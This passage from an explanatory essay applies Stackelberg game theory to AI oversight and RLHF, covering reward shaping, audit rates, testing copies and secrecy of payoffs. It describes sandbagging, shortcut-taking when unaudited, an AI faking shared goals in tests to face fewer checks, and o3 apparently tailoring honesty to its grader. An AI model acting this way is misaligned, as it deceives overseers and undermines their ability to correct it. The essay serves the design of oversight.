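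An overseer who underestimates an AI will probably check it less, so a strategic AI has a reason to appear weaker than it is, a behavior AI researchers call sandbagging. An overseer therefore can't safely rely on out-steering an AI without knowing how capable it is.

### Who moves first?

In iterative RLHF, the designer and the AI take turns as the Stackelberg leader, the side whose choice is fixed while the other adapts. The designer leads while the policy trains against a fixed reward model, and the AI leads while the reward model retrains on the policy's fixed outputs.

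Gauthier and colleagues model the retraining step, so their AI moves first. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models the other step, in which the designer chooses a reward and the AI then maximises that reward minus the usual drift penalty. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) instead uses two policies, one that writes an answer and another that sees the answer and tries to improve on it.

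| Formulation | Leader | Follower | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | The AI | The reward model | How should an AI allow for retraining? |
| Wang and colleagues | The designer | The AI | Which reward produces the best answers? |
| Pásztor and colleagues | A policy that answers | A policy that revises | Which answers are hardest to improve on? |

None of these orders is the only correct one, but the designer is the more natural leader over a whole training run because the reward model usually changes far less often than the policy.

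Leading lets a designer choose a reward for the behaviour it will produce. In Wang and colleagues' example, a model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these answers at 1 and 2. The trained model's probabilities follow the formula

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the drift penalty, here 1.

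| Reward for left-leaning answer | Reward for neutral answer | Chance of neutral answer | Average value to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 23% | 1.23 |
| 0 | 3 | 69% | 1.69 |

Exaggerating the user's preference serves the user better than reporting it accurately, because it offsets the model's original bias. Larger rewards would shift the model further but would also encourage reward hacking, so Wang and colleagues cap them. They proved that the best capped reward gives the maximum to answers above a threshold and zero to those below it. The threshold equals the average value that the trained model delivers, which is 1.69 here. To set this threshold, the designer must already have a good estimate of what each answer is worth, so the result doesn't mean that raters should give only pass-or-fail labels.

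Commitment also lets a leader keep to a rule that it would later be tempted to drop. Suppose an AI gains 1 from an undetected shortcut and loses 4 if an overseer catches it. If the overseer checks more than 20% of the AI's outputs, shortcuts are no longer worthwhile. But once the AI stops taking them, the overseer finds nothing, and one that learns from each result may cut back its checks until shortcuts are worthwhile again. A committed overseer keeps checking, and the AI doesn't have to believe any promise that it will, because, as Hartline explains, a no-regret learner that faces a fixed strategy will learn the best reply to it.

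In the game used by Pásztor and colleagues, the follower sees the leader's actual answer, so the leader gains nothing by choosing at random. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the follower can beat whatever the leader writes. An overseer should therefore commit to a rate of checking but conceal which outputs it will check, because an AI that knew could take shortcuts on the rest.

### Powers that players lack

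A developer has powers over an AI that no player in these games has over an opponent. Several of these powers directly change one of the three factors in the steering term: the AI's stake, its leverage, or how far the overseer moves.

| Power | What it interrupts | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the reward model | How far the reward model moves | Its existing errors |
| Train the reward model on data the AI didn't write | The AI's leverage | Blind spots on the AI's newest outputs |
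| Change the AI's reward | Its stake in the overseer's behaviour | Accidental influence |
| Restore an earlier reward model | The rewards from past steering | Changes in raters and developers |
| Restore an earlier AI | What the AI has since learned about its overseers | Any steering the earlier version had already learned |
| Test copies of the AI | The AI's advantage in practice | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |

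Testing copies may be the most valuable of these, because a developer can restart an AI any number of times, while the AI can't restart a human overseer.

*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much restarting can help. Against some mean-based learners, the number of rounds a leader needs to find a nearly optimal commitment grows exponentially with the number of its own actions. If the leader has an accurate simulator that it can restart, the number of rounds grows only polynomially.

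Mean-based learners are slow to test because they remember everything, so each test has to outweigh all the earlier ones. Suppose the first test takes 10 rounds and each later test takes ten times as long as the one before it. Five tests would then take 111,110 rounds, compared with 50 if the leader can restart the learner between tests.

Any inaccuracy in the simulator reduces what the leader can achieve. A copy of the AI should be a very accurate simulator, provided the AI behaves the same way in tests as in use. The result also gives developers a reason to keep the reward model's weights away from the AI, because with them it could rehearse against its own copy of the reward model.

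### Keeping payoffs secret

Secrecy tries to deny the AI the knowledge that steering requires. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, proved that if a shaper doesn't know the learner's payoffs, no method will earn it the Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner. Their proof uses a game in which the learner could be either of two types. With their small constant set to 0.1, the payoffs are:

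| Shaper, learner | Shaper's payoff | Payoff to a learner that prefers Right | Payoff to a learner that wants to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Up, Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Down, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Down, Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

If the learner prefers Right, the shaper does best by playing Down, which earns it 0.1 a round. If the learner prefers to match, the shaper can play Up just over half the time. Left is then the learner's better reply, and the shaper earns almost 0.5 a round.

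Suppose the learner always plays Right. A shaper that does well against the type that prefers Right must play Down nearly every round. But Right is also the matching type's best reply to Down, so a matching learner has almost no regret either. The shaper never discovers that it could have earned more. If the shaper tries Up too often, the learner switches to a standard no-regret rule, which keeps its regret low. By hiding its type, the matching learner earns about 1 a round instead of 0.5.

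The theorem doesn't show that any particular secretive overseer is safe, because the learner in the proof is tailored to the shaper it faces. A shaper can also succeed if it can discover the learner's best replies without spending too many rounds on the search. It doesn't need the exact payoffs, and it can allow for errors by choosing a strategy slightly away from any point where the learner would change its reply. Zhang and colleagues give two examples of learners that reveal enough:

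- A learner with two actions always shifts towards the one that would have done better in the last round. The direction of each shift tells the shaper which side of the tipping point it is on. If the shaper also has two actions, ten steps of repeated halving locate the tipping point to about one part in a thousand.
- A learner uses mirror ascent, a family of gradient-based rules, with a step size and other settings that the shaper knows. Each update reveals something about the payoffs behind it. Random noise in the updates slows the shaper down, but it averages out.

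Developers train reward models by gradient steps too, so an AI that knew the training method and could see how its scores changed might recover much of what a developer tried to hide. An overseer that adapts quickly may also reveal more. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a shaper can learn to steer learners that keep their regret low over every stretch of rounds.

### Pretending to want something else

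A learner can also mislead a shaper that already has the right information. Handina and colleagues consider a shaper whose prediction of the learner's payoffs may be wrong. The shaper wants to earn close to its Stackelberg value if the prediction is accurate and to have no regret if it isn't. They prove that in some games no method can guarantee both.

In the proof, the learner responds to the shaper's best commitment as if the learner's own payoffs were different. A cautious shaper can't tell whether its prediction is wrong or the learner is pretending, so it abandons a correct prediction. The learner loses little because it pretends for only a vanishing share of the rounds. The pretence works only because the shaper insists on protection against a bad prediction. If the shaper were willing to trust its prediction, it could wait until the learner gave in.

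The AI can also pretend to have different goals if the overseer leads and learns what the AI wants by watching it. The AI is then the follower. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes followers that copy the behaviour of another type so that a learning leader chooses the wrong strategy. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) proves that a follower can always compute its most profitable fake payoffs efficiently. An AI would be using this kind of deception if it acted in tests as if it shared its developer's goals in order to face fewer checks later.

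The damage from manipulation has limits. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) studies a follower that knows the leader's learning rule but has a limited budget for distorting what the leader observes. In the class of games it covers, a simple learning policy keeps the leader's worst-case regret within a constant factor of the lowest possible. In one example, the follower's distortion helped the leader by partly correcting a bias in its estimates.

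### What should an overseer hide?

Pretence harms an overseer more than a player, because the AI is trained on the overseer's signals. A developer who rewarded bad answers to hide a preference for good ones would teach the AI to give bad answers. The exaggerated reward in Wang and colleagues' example is much safer, since it never gives a worse answer a higher reward than a better one.

Hiding the goal without lying about it has a similar problem. The learner that always plays Right hides its goal by behaving the same way whatever it wants, but a rater who did that would produce useless labels, because training requires the overseer's judgements to reveal what the overseer prefers. An AI left to guess may also look for clues about what will score well, as the later version of o3 seemed to do when its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

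Telling an AI honestly what is wanted gives up some protection, since a shaper that knows the learner's payoffs can steer it more easily. But that protection was already weak for an overseer. It makes more sense to be open about the standard and hide the details that would help an AI get around it, such as which outputs the overseer will audit, what the hidden tests contain, who will rate an answer and when the overseer will retrain the reward model. The AI does not need these details to know what good work is. The audit rate can be public, because a 20% chance of a check deters shortcuts only if the AI expects it.
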